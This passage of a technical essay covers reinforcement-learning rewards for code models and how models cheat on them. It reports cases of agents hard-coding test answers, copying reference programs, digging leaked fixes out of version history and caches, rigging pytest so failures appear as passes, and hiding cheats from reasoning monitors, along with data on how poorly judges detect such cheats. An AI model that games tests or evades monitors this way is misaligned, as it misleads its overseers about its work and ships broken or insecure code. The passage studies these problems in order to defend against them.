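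Closeness is most useful when the model's programs usually work and the weakness has a local fix, such as sending a database value separately or checking an array index. It is a poor guide in three situations:

- **The original is broken.** A correct solution may need a different structure, and the reward makes that structure less attractive.
- **The fix needs a redesign.** A program that loads objects with Python's `pickle`, which can run hidden commands, may need a new file format and code to check every field. This can easily add more than 50% to a short program.
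- **The fix makes the code shorter.** If one safe library call replaces a long home-made filter, the program may lose 40% of its lines. With a similarity of 0.6, it would score 0.9, less than the insecure original's 2.

The formula would penalize redesigns less if its last term applied only when the length score is positive, and if the penalty for programs that are too long were −0.5 instead of −2. The long fix would then score 2.5, the unchanged insecure program 2 and the empty program 1. Wu and colleagues did not test this version, and it would need an upper limit to discourage padding.

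Using several references would make the reward less dependent on one answer. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) samples several programs, groups those that have the same structure after the names in them are replaced, and uses the agreement between them to choose a target. This can remove a mistake that appears only once. But if most of the samples share a vulnerability, the target would contain it too.

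### Compiling the code and running a few tests

The addition that requires the least computation is a check that the program parses. SecCoderX already builds a syntax tree for every program, so it could detect syntax errors with almost no extra computation. *DHRCL* scores the share of a program's parts that parse without errors, weighted by their length, which gives partial credit to a program with one bad line. Compiling catches more errors, such as undeclared variables in C. A compiler can check a single C function without building a whole program, provided the code declares everything it uses.

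Passing these checks should only be a condition for receiving the security reward, because they are easy to satisfy. The faulty `transfer` function, for instance, would parse and run without an error. Rewarding each stage separately, as Sijwali and Saha's scale does, could encourage the model to write programs that merely run.

A few smoke tests, which check basic behavior on ordinary inputs, would find many of the remaining failures. They do not need expected answers written in advance, because the software can run the reference program and the new program on the same inputs and compare the results. For example, if the test transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to one holding 50, the reference program leaves 70 and 80, while the faulty version leaves 130 and 20. If the security score depended on passing this test, the faulty version's total would fall from 8 to 2.

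The inputs must be harmless, because a security fix should change what happens during an attack. The software should also ignore inputs that make the reference crash, such as the name O'Brien in the version of `find_user` that builds its query by joining strings. The comparison still treats as correct any wrong answer the original gives without crashing, so a person or a stronger model should check some of the expected results.

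Preparing the inputs and a safe place to run the code takes more work than counting lines, but running the tests need not be slow. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for contest programs, running eight tests on every program from a SecCoderX training run would take about 46 hours, and using only two or three inputs per program would take less. Programs that need a database or a network would take longer to set up and run, so it may be practical to start with tasks that only process text or numbers.

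## How models cheat on coding rewards, and what stops them

Tests would show that the `transfer` function moves money the wrong way, but they also give a model new ways to earn a reward without doing the task. A program under test can often read the test cases, interfere with the software that runs them, or find the correct answer somewhere on the same computer.

### How one cheat can take over training

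Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels, small programs that carry out a calculation quickly on a graphics processor. Each task came with a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The training software ran the kernel and the reference on random inputs and compared the results. A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

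$$0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where $T$ is the running time. A correct kernel that is twice as fast as the reference therefore scores 2.3.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program into its answer or called it from there. Tests on random inputs can't catch either, because both give the right results. Both also take about as long as the reference, so they score about 1.3. A working kernel that the model wrote itself scores only 0.8 if it takes twice as long as the reference.

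GRPO reinforces such a cheat most strongly when every honest attempt fails, as happens on an impossible task. If one of ten rollouts cheats and the other nine fail honestly, the cheat gets an advantage of +3 and each honest failure gets −0.33. The next table adds honest successes that earn the same reward as the cheat.

| Honest successes beside the one cheat | Advantage of each success, cheat included | Advantage of each failure | Cheat's share of the positive advantage |
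|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 100% |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 20% |
| 8 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 11% |

A cheat that starts out very rare can still become the model's dominant behavior. If the model cheats on 1% of its attempts at a task and never succeeds honestly, about 90% of the groups of attempts provide no learning signal, and the rest reinforce the cheat.

Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that sometimes wrote correct kernels from the start. This reduces the share of reinforcement that goes to cheating, but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If a group contains one copy scoring 1.3, one slow but genuine kernel scoring 0.8 and eight failures, the copy gets +2.51 and the genuine kernel +1.36.

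On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model did find a subtler shortcut. It wrote kernels for the simple operations and left the time-consuming ones, where a faster kernel would have helped most, to PyTorch. The researchers responded with a stricter check that gives 0 to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also rejects legitimate programs that leave an operation to PyTorch because its version is already fast.

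With 16 attempts of eight rounds each, the trained model wrote at least one correct kernel for 82% of the test tasks, up from 56% before training. These figures reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how much the stricter check contributed.

### Hard-coded answers

The simplest way to pass a known test is to hard-code its answer. A version of `find_user` could return Alice's record when the name is "alice" and an empty list for every other name. It would pass both original tests without opening the database, and it would pass the security check because it contains no query. Rewarding security only when the tests pass therefore does not protect against hard-coding.

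Models cheat much more often when the tests are faulty. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) on 154 hard contest problems. The agents worked in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for instance because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. According to the published percentages, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at the ambiguous problems and in 4 of 435 attempts at the others.

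The first remedy is therefore to repair or remove faulty tasks. The second is to score programs on tests that the model can't read, so that stored answers don't help. However, a program can pass hidden tests without solving the problem in general. One heuristic in *EvilGenie* was to solve small inputs properly and return a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify such heuristics separately from cheating because they may be the model's best effort. Claude Code used a heuristic on 30 of the 145 unambiguous problems, and three of those programs passed every test, including the hidden ones.

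Testing on fresh random inputs gives better coverage than a fixed set of hidden tests. It requires a trusted solution to supply the expected outputs, and the program being tested must have no way to call that solution.

### Answers left in the environment

Many tasks for coding agents come from real software projects in which someone has already fixed the bug or written the missing feature. If the task's creator leaves a trace of that work behind, the agent can copy it.

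*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on several kinds of task together, reports that its agent copied existing solutions during both training and evaluation. In a task based on the web framework Django, the agent looked up the official fix in the project's version history and applied it. In other tasks, it copied the missing code from a build folder or a second copy of the source. The researchers deleted the version history that revealed the fixes, the build files and the extra copies.

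Some traces of the answer are harder to anticipate. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes tasks in which one agent deletes a feature from a working project and the model in training has to write it again. On one task, the model found a leftover type-checker cache and decoded it to recover the definition of a deleted function. On another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both cases with agents that monitored the training.

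A list of files to delete covers only the leaks that someone has thought of. For its model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi therefore used a separate agent to look for ways to cheat in each training environment. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that its cleaning had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and reran the agent until it could no longer cheat in any environment. This is a more thorough test than a fixed list, but a policy that becomes more capable during training may still find a way to cheat that the agent missed.

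Blocking access to outside material has similar limits. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the site where many projects publish their code and its history, agents tried other commands, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

Removing the answer doesn't stop models from looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. The attempts started with the project's history, moved on to the version-control system's internal files that store that history, and ended with a search of the whole disk for newer source code or hidden tests. The models differed in how often they did this and how far they went.

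Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That would fit the arithmetic of rare successes, but we can't establish where the models learned it by observing them after training. Reading a project's history is also a normal part of programming. It becomes cheating when the model is supposed to work out the fix itself and instead searches the history for a finished one.

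### Interfering with the test software

The model's code often runs in the same process as the tests, which gives it some control over the result. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways a program can interfere: ending the test run early while reporting success, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and adding a settings file that makes failures appear as passes.

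They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard contest problems for 500 steps of GRPO. The reward came mainly from pytest, a common Python test framework, and all three methods of cheating work on it. The models had learned about these methods either from their instructions or from documents in an earlier stage of training. To audit the results, they ran each program in a separate process, called its function directly and compared the output as text.

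All four models learned to cheat. When the instructions described ways to cheat, the share of programs passing pytest rose during training while the share passing the stricter check stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. The training update depends on the reward, and a successful cheat earns the same reward whether or not the instructions forbid it.

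The stricter check would block all three methods if it supplied the reward. But it can't distinguish a stored answer from a computed one. After training on documents, the two Qwen models hard-coded the test answers in most of their programs that passed the check. The check can also reject legitimate programs for unrelated reasons. For agents that edit files, *Maco-RL* adds another safeguard by keeping protected copies of the tests and restoring them before the final score.

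### Removing the feature that carries the risk

The most extreme way to satisfy a security check is to write an empty program, and SecCoderX's length score discourages this. A model can also keep most of the program and remove only the part that could be vulnerable.

Suppose the task is to list users in an order the visitor chooses, such as by name or by date. A database query can't take a column name as a separate value the way it takes a user's name, so a secure program needs its own list of permitted columns. A model could instead ignore the visitor's choice and always sort by name. The code would have no injection flaw, so it would pass even a perfect security check, and it would also pass any test in which the visitor chooses to sort by name. Its length and structure might hardly differ from the reference program's, so SecCoderX's other scores would give little protection.

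The remedy is to test the risky feature itself with harmless input, in this case by requesting the users sorted by date. SecCoderX's tasks have CWE labels, which a test writer could use to decide what to cover. A task labelled CWE-89 (SQL injection) needs a test that depends on the text in the query, and one labelled CWE-59 (link following) needs a test that writes a file.

Such tests catch a missing feature more reliably than one that works for only some valid inputs. A version of `find_user` that rejects every name containing an apostrophe passes a test with "alice" but can't find O'Brien. The tests therefore also need unusual but valid inputs, and there may be many kinds.

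A model could also attack the checker directly. Bandit, like many analysers, lets programmers silence a warning with a comment, so the training software should configure it to ignore such comments. A learned detector lacks this feature, but comments are still part of its input, and a confident explanation of why the code is safe might influence its verdict. Removing comments before the check prevents this, but also removes some information about what the code is meant to do.

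### Exploiting the format rule

Discarding answers that the training software can't read or run creates a loophole. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor's coding agent, Composer, exploited it. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the negative reward.

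Discarded examples earned no reward, but the model probably learned to produce them because training penalised failed attempts with valid calls. The penalties made those attempts less probable. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so other responses, including broken calls, became more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

Rewarding good form is also risky. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model increasingly wrote kernels that compiled or ran but were incorrect. Jackson and colleagues mention a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. It is safer to give no reward for correct form alone and to treat an invalid answer as a failure.

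The cost of this rule is that a nearly correct program with one syntax error scores no better than nonsense. Baronio and colleagues found that this discouraged promising kernels, and progress stopped after about 50 steps. They then let the model revise each kernel over four rounds, using the errors and timings from the previous attempt. Each round earned its own score plus a discounted share of later scores:

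$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of the kernel in round $i$. If the first draft fails to compile and the second scores 1.1, the first draft earns $0.4 \times 1.1 = 0.44$. A broken draft gets credit only if a correct kernel follows, so compiling alone still earns no reward.

### Detecting cheats

No set of safeguards is complete, so the people running the training also need to detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared three methods: held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and language models that read the problem and the final program. A person then reviewed 27 suspicious solutions.

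The table gives the errors that seven language-model judges made on 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code.

| Judge | False alarms, unambiguous problems | Misses, unambiguous problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
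| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The better judges made almost no mistakes on the unambiguous problems, but the sample is tiny. Gabor and colleagues count 12 real cases of cheating in all, and their percentages imply that only four were on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses a third of all cheats would still catch all four about 20% of the time. Nobody checked every solution that the methods left unflagged, so the methods may all have missed some cheats.

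Held-out tests added little to the judges' results. Among the three agents' solutions to the unambiguous problems, they flagged nine that had passed the visible tests. By the published percentages, two of these were cheats, three were heuristics and four were honest programs with a mistake. The held-out tests missed three other cheats. Two of those programs also failed the visible tests, so they would have earned nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. In the third, Gemini had modified the test script although its program was correct. Held-out tests may therefore be more useful for withholding undeserved rewards in training than this comparison suggests.

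The check on test files detects direct tampering but not the reason for it. In six cases, Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

Judges do much worse on cheats that are harder to recognise. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a collection of 517 records of agents at work, 249 of them honest. The cheats cover 54 types, such as changing a test or raising a time limit instead of making slow code faster. A language model wrote the records, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

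Deshpande and colleagues measured detection with the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 for cheats and the F1 for honest attempts. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% when given one record at a time. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of cheats and honest attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest attempt but missed a large share of the cheats. The judging models often accepted a cheat because the user in the record had approved the result or because the agent had admitted what it did.

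Showing GPT-5.2 several records together raised its score to 63%. This suits GRPO, which already produces a group of attempts at each task, although TRACE grouped records at random rather than by task. Across the models, judges also identified the type of cheat more accurately when 90% of the records in a group were honest than when 25% were. Comparing records should therefore work best early in training, before cheating becomes common.

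The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because the judges read different kinds of records. *EvilGenie*'s judges read one short program, where a list of hard-coded answers is easy to spot. The records in TRACE average 26 messages and include cheats that look like ordinary engineering decisions. A judge that is good at spotting hard-coded answers may therefore be unreliable when it reviews an agent's whole attempt.

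The model's reasoning can also provide evidence of cheating, but it often omits the cheat. When Hu and colleagues' models had learned about the exploits from documents, their reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the cheats by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma. Penalising a model for the intentions it shows in its reasoning can also teach it to hide them.

### Rewards from users' decisions

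Instead of running tests, a company can take its reward from what users do with the model's code. Cursor has done this with Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with three rewards:

- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

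If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to make one only when that chance is above 25%. Rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$ would set the threshold at any chosen $t$. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

Online training needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). Users benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to reject.

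Composer does longer tasks, and Cursor bases Composer's reward on how users respond to the results. Cursor can release an improved version every five hours, after checking it on benchmarks. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

This reward also created a loophole. Part of it depended on the edits Composer made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses containing an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Making no suggestion is often the right choice in Tab, but a Composer user has usually asked for an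 edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat when real users judge its work, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. That is plausible for refusals and broken programs, but much less so for security flaws. A programmer who tries the first version of `find_user` sees it return the right user and may never discover the injection flaw. Suppose users accept this vulnerable version 60% of the time and the secure version 50% of the time because it looks less familiar. With the Tab rewards, the vulnerable version earns 0.35 on average and the secure one 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the vulnerable version. User feedback therefore needs a separate security check just as much as unit tests do.

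### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one set of tasks may cheat on others. Hu and colleagues found that their models also cheated on held-out problems. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received "character training", meant to instil good values, before being rewarded in coding environments that allowed cheating. In a later evaluation, it still cheated on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions and so could be passed only by cheating.

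Cheating can also pass from one model to another through shared code. Hu and colleagues gave other models examples from a cheating model to use as references for new tasks. The next table shows how often the new programs contained a confirmed cheat when a model had ten examples.

| Model that received the examples | Examples using a settings file | Examples ending the test early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
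| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The settings file may spread more easily because it looks like a normal part of a project's test software. Having the model or a separate reviewing model check the code reduced the number of cheats in the final programs, but the reviewing models also rejected some genuine solutions.

More seriously, learning to cheat may make a model behave badly in matters unrelated to code. Two Anthropic studies offer differing evidence on this. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues, linked cheating learned in Anthropic's own training environments to broader misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour beyond the original tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, who copied parts of its design, the study gave models knowledge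 of ways to fool the tests and then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The study also found misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe.

The second study, by Qi and colleagues, appeared in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated widely on tasks that resembled tests or benchmarks. On tasks without grading, hacking or benchmarks, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do.

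The studies' results may differ because the models learned different things. A model can learn that breaking rules is acceptable in general, or only that it should do whatever a grader rewards. Either one produces the same cheating during training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on what the model believes the grader will reward. A reward-seeking model would behave normally when it sees no grader, as Qi and colleagues' model did.

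How a model interprets its own cheating could also affect its behavior on other tasks. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when the training requests gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on cybersecurity. Likewise, a model that treats fooling a faulty test as part of the exercise may not behave badly elsewhere.

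*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a version of this idea. It first trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on rewards as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded the model for cheating on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent broader misalignment. A harmless interpretation may therefore have to come from the training situation itself, or the explanation may be wrong. The two Anthropic studies also used different models and environments, so their results alone don't show which difference mattered.

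Both results give people training a code model reason to repair faulty environments and to test the finished model with and without a visible grader. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged in an assessment that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets.

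## When the reward keeps rising and the code gets worse

Once someone finds and blocks a single exploit, such as a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes, the reward works as intended. But over-optimisation can happen without an exploit. Every automatic score has many small errors, and as training goes on, the policy's high rewards depend more and more on them. The reward keeps rising, but at some point the programs start to get worse.

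Suppose a reward model has learned that programs with more input checks tend to be more secure. Early in training this helps, because the policy adds checks that were missing. Later it adds more checks to programs that already have enough, until a function like `find_user` rejects names with spaces or apostrophes. None of these checks is a cheat, so a reviewer looking for cheating may find nothing wrong.

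*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways a score can mislead, including random error. If a score is true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, only about half of any rise in the score is real, so quality still improves, but by less than the score. Quality falls only if the link between score and quality breaks down, which can happen once the policy writes programs unlike those the reward model learned from. The excessive input checks are an example.

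### A formula for the rise and fall

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then used PPO to train a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models, and scored its answers with the gold model too.

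The gold score, which counts as the true reward in this experiment, rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, the gain in true reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains from following the reward model, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

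| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The formula also shows that overshooting the peak by a given factor loses more of the possible gain than stopping short by the same factor. A policy that has moved $x$ times the distance to the peak has a share $x(1 - \log x)$ of the best possible gain, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At half the distance it has 85% of the gain, and at twice the distance it has 61%. In Gao and colleagues' runs, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so these shares also apply approximately to training time.

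Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so policy size mattered less than one might expect.

For a code model, the formula suggests the shape of the curve but can't give a safe limit. Gao and colleagues fitted it to GPT-3 models that answered general instructions, using learned models of human preferences as the reward. They chose it after trying several formulas, and it probably fails close to the starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods such as DPO, but that a simple parabola in $d$ fits about as well. Code rewards often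 come from tests or fixed rules, and a policy that discovers an exploit may get worse suddenly instead of gradually. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formula may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the score.

### Six security rewards under the same training

Le and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in secure code by training two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on each of six security rewards. They used REAL's SecCodePLT+ dataset, which has 164 held-out tasks. In every run, half the reward was the share of unit tests passed and half was a security score. That score came from REAL's static analyser, SecCodePRM's learned scores for blocks of code, FALCON's executed attacks, or the plain average of two of these.

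They trained each model on each reward with three random seeds. The table gives Func-Sec@1, the percentage of held-out tasks on which a single program passes both the functional and the security tests. None of the rewards used the held-out tests.

| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
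| REAL + SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON + REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Every policy's own training reward rose steadily. With the smaller model, however, the held-out results for REAL and SecCodePRM eventually fell while their rewards were still rising, a sign of over-optimisation. The evidence is less clear for the larger model. Its policies also did 12 to 14 points worse with REAL or SecCodePRM than with FALCON, but Le and colleagues describe a decline only for the smaller model.

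Held-out results can also fall because a policy has memorised the training tasks, and each policy here wrote 400 programs for every training task. The held-out measurement changes both the tasks and the grading method, so it can't fully separate memorisation from over-optimisation. Running REAL's analyser on the held-out programs would help. If it found fewer flaws while the programs failed the security tests more often, the policy would have over-optimised the analyser. Memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the fall, though, because all six rewards used the same tasks and number of passes, yet their results differ widely.

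The policies trained with FALCON, alone or in combination, also stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence. This may have contributed to their better results, or they may have stayed closer because the reward had fewer errors to exploit.

Le and colleagues developed FALCON, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet. The comparison may favour FALCON for two reasons. Its reward used attacks prepared specifically for each training task. The held-out security tests, like FALCON, run programs on attack inputs, so they may miss the same vulnerabilities. A comparison by another group, with experts reviewing some of the programs, would be stronger evidence.

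### Why only some combinations helped

Adding FALCON to REAL or SecCodePRM raised the held-out score by 14 to 23 points, while combining REAL and SecCodePRM did no better than REAL alone. This is probably because REAL and SecCodePRM both check the source code without running it, so a program that looks safe but isn't can pass both. The next table shows the effect with simplified scores, where 1 means the check found nothing wrong.

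| Program | REAL | SecCodePRM | FALCON | REAL + SecCodePRM | FALCON + REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks safe, but an attack succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Has a visible flaw that no attack triggers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When REAL is combined with SecCodePRM, the program that only looks safe earns as much reward as the secure one. Combining REAL with FALCON gives the secure program the highest score, because each check catches what the other misses.

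Le and colleagues do not report how often REAL and SecCodePRM make the same mistakes, so this explanation is an inference. The average of the two performed almost the same as REAL alone on both models, which could also mean that SecCodePRM's score varied too little within groups to have much influence. But SecCodePRM clearly influenced the larger model, where adding it to FALCON raised the result from 68.70 to 77.26.

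It is less certain that FALCON itself benefits from being combined with another method. It gained 8 to 9 points in two of the four cases but only 2 to 3 points in the other two, which is about four of the 164 tasks and could be chance. REAL was the better addition for the smaller model and SecCodePRM for the larger one.

### What ensembles can correct

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Le and colleagues contrast their result for REAL and SecCodePRM with earlier work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but the earlier work depended on how the scores were combined. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three methods:

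- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores times a constant

Suppose four of five reward models give a flawed program 0.4 and the fifth wrongly gives it 1, while all five give a sound program 0.5. The flawed program ranks first by mean score, 0.52 to 0.5. Two more cautious methods put it second: taking the lowest score, which gives it 0.4, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean, which gives it 0.49 when the penalty constant is 0.5. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean doesn't protect against a single model that scores too high, and Le and colleagues used the mean.

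The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and an ensemble of five small reward models. In one version, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the ensemble chose the best of many sampled answers, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

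An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members make, however their scores are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separate pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet they disagreed about the answers a policy produced after training on one of them. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run, and they made better ensembles.

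Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared weaknesses that the policies exploited. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. For secure code, it therefore seems better to combine checks that use different evidence, such as source code and executed attacks, than to train several copies of one detector.

The drawback of taking the lowest score here is that a program would lose the security reward whenever any check raised a false alarm. If two checks each wrongly flagged 10% of secure programs, independently, 19% of secure programs would lose it. Le and colleagues' average is less cautious, but with it one false alarm removes at most half the security score.

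### The same gap without any training

A model can also exploit a faulty check without any change to its weights, when it revises its programs in response to feedback. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write solutions to CWEval's 119 tasks and revise them over five rounds, with one of four sources of security feedback. The table compares the percentage-point rise in the share of programs that each source judged secure with the rise in Func-Sec@1 on hidden tests.

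| Feedback | Rise by its own verdicts | Rise on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Language model judging the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Tests and expected outputs written by a language model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the number of programs that passed all the hidden tests rose from 73 to 103. With the language-model judge, the total did not change, because six more Python tasks passed but four fewer C++ tasks and two fewer Go tasks did. The judge's feedback therefore helped some programs and harmed others, which could not be seen in its verdicts.

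CodeQL found little to correct, but the improvement it reported was real. The tests written by a language model did worst, probably because some of their expected outputs were wrong and the coding model changed correct programs to match them. FALCON's probes avoid this problem because they don't predict outputs.

The two columns measure slightly different things. The feedback sources judged only security, while the hidden tests also required the program to work. A revision that removed a vulnerability but broke the program would therefore widen the gap even if the security verdict was correct.

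### Stopping in time

The most direct protection is to grade the policy during training with tests that are not used in the reward, and to keep the version that scores best. This can take little compute. Le and colleagues' runs lasted roughly 500 steps. Checking the policy every 25 steps, with four programs for each of the 164 held-out tasks, would mean generating about 13,000 programs, or 5% of the number generated in training.

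One low test score is not enough reason to stop training. If the model writes one program per task, a score of about 60% on 164 tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a fall of 3 points may be chance. It is safer to save the model at every check, continue training until the score has fallen over several checks, and then return to the version that scored best. If the training reward is still rising at that point, further training on that reward is unlikely to help.

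A KL penalty also restrains the policy, but it doesn't correct the reward's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs omit the penalty.

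The penalty can be too small or too large. Le and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001 would subtract only about 0.05 from a reward of up to 1 at a KL divergence of 54.6, where the example above has lost its whole gain. Their smaller model's results with REAL and SecCodePRM fell despite the penalty.

A strong KL penalty can prevent useful learning as well as cheating. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without a penalty cheated in 49.8% of cases when its instructions cast it as a programmer. A heavier KL penalty reduced the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the starting model's. The paper proposes penalizing only outputs that the starting model would rarely produce in its default persona. This reduced cheating and kept the gains in accuracy.

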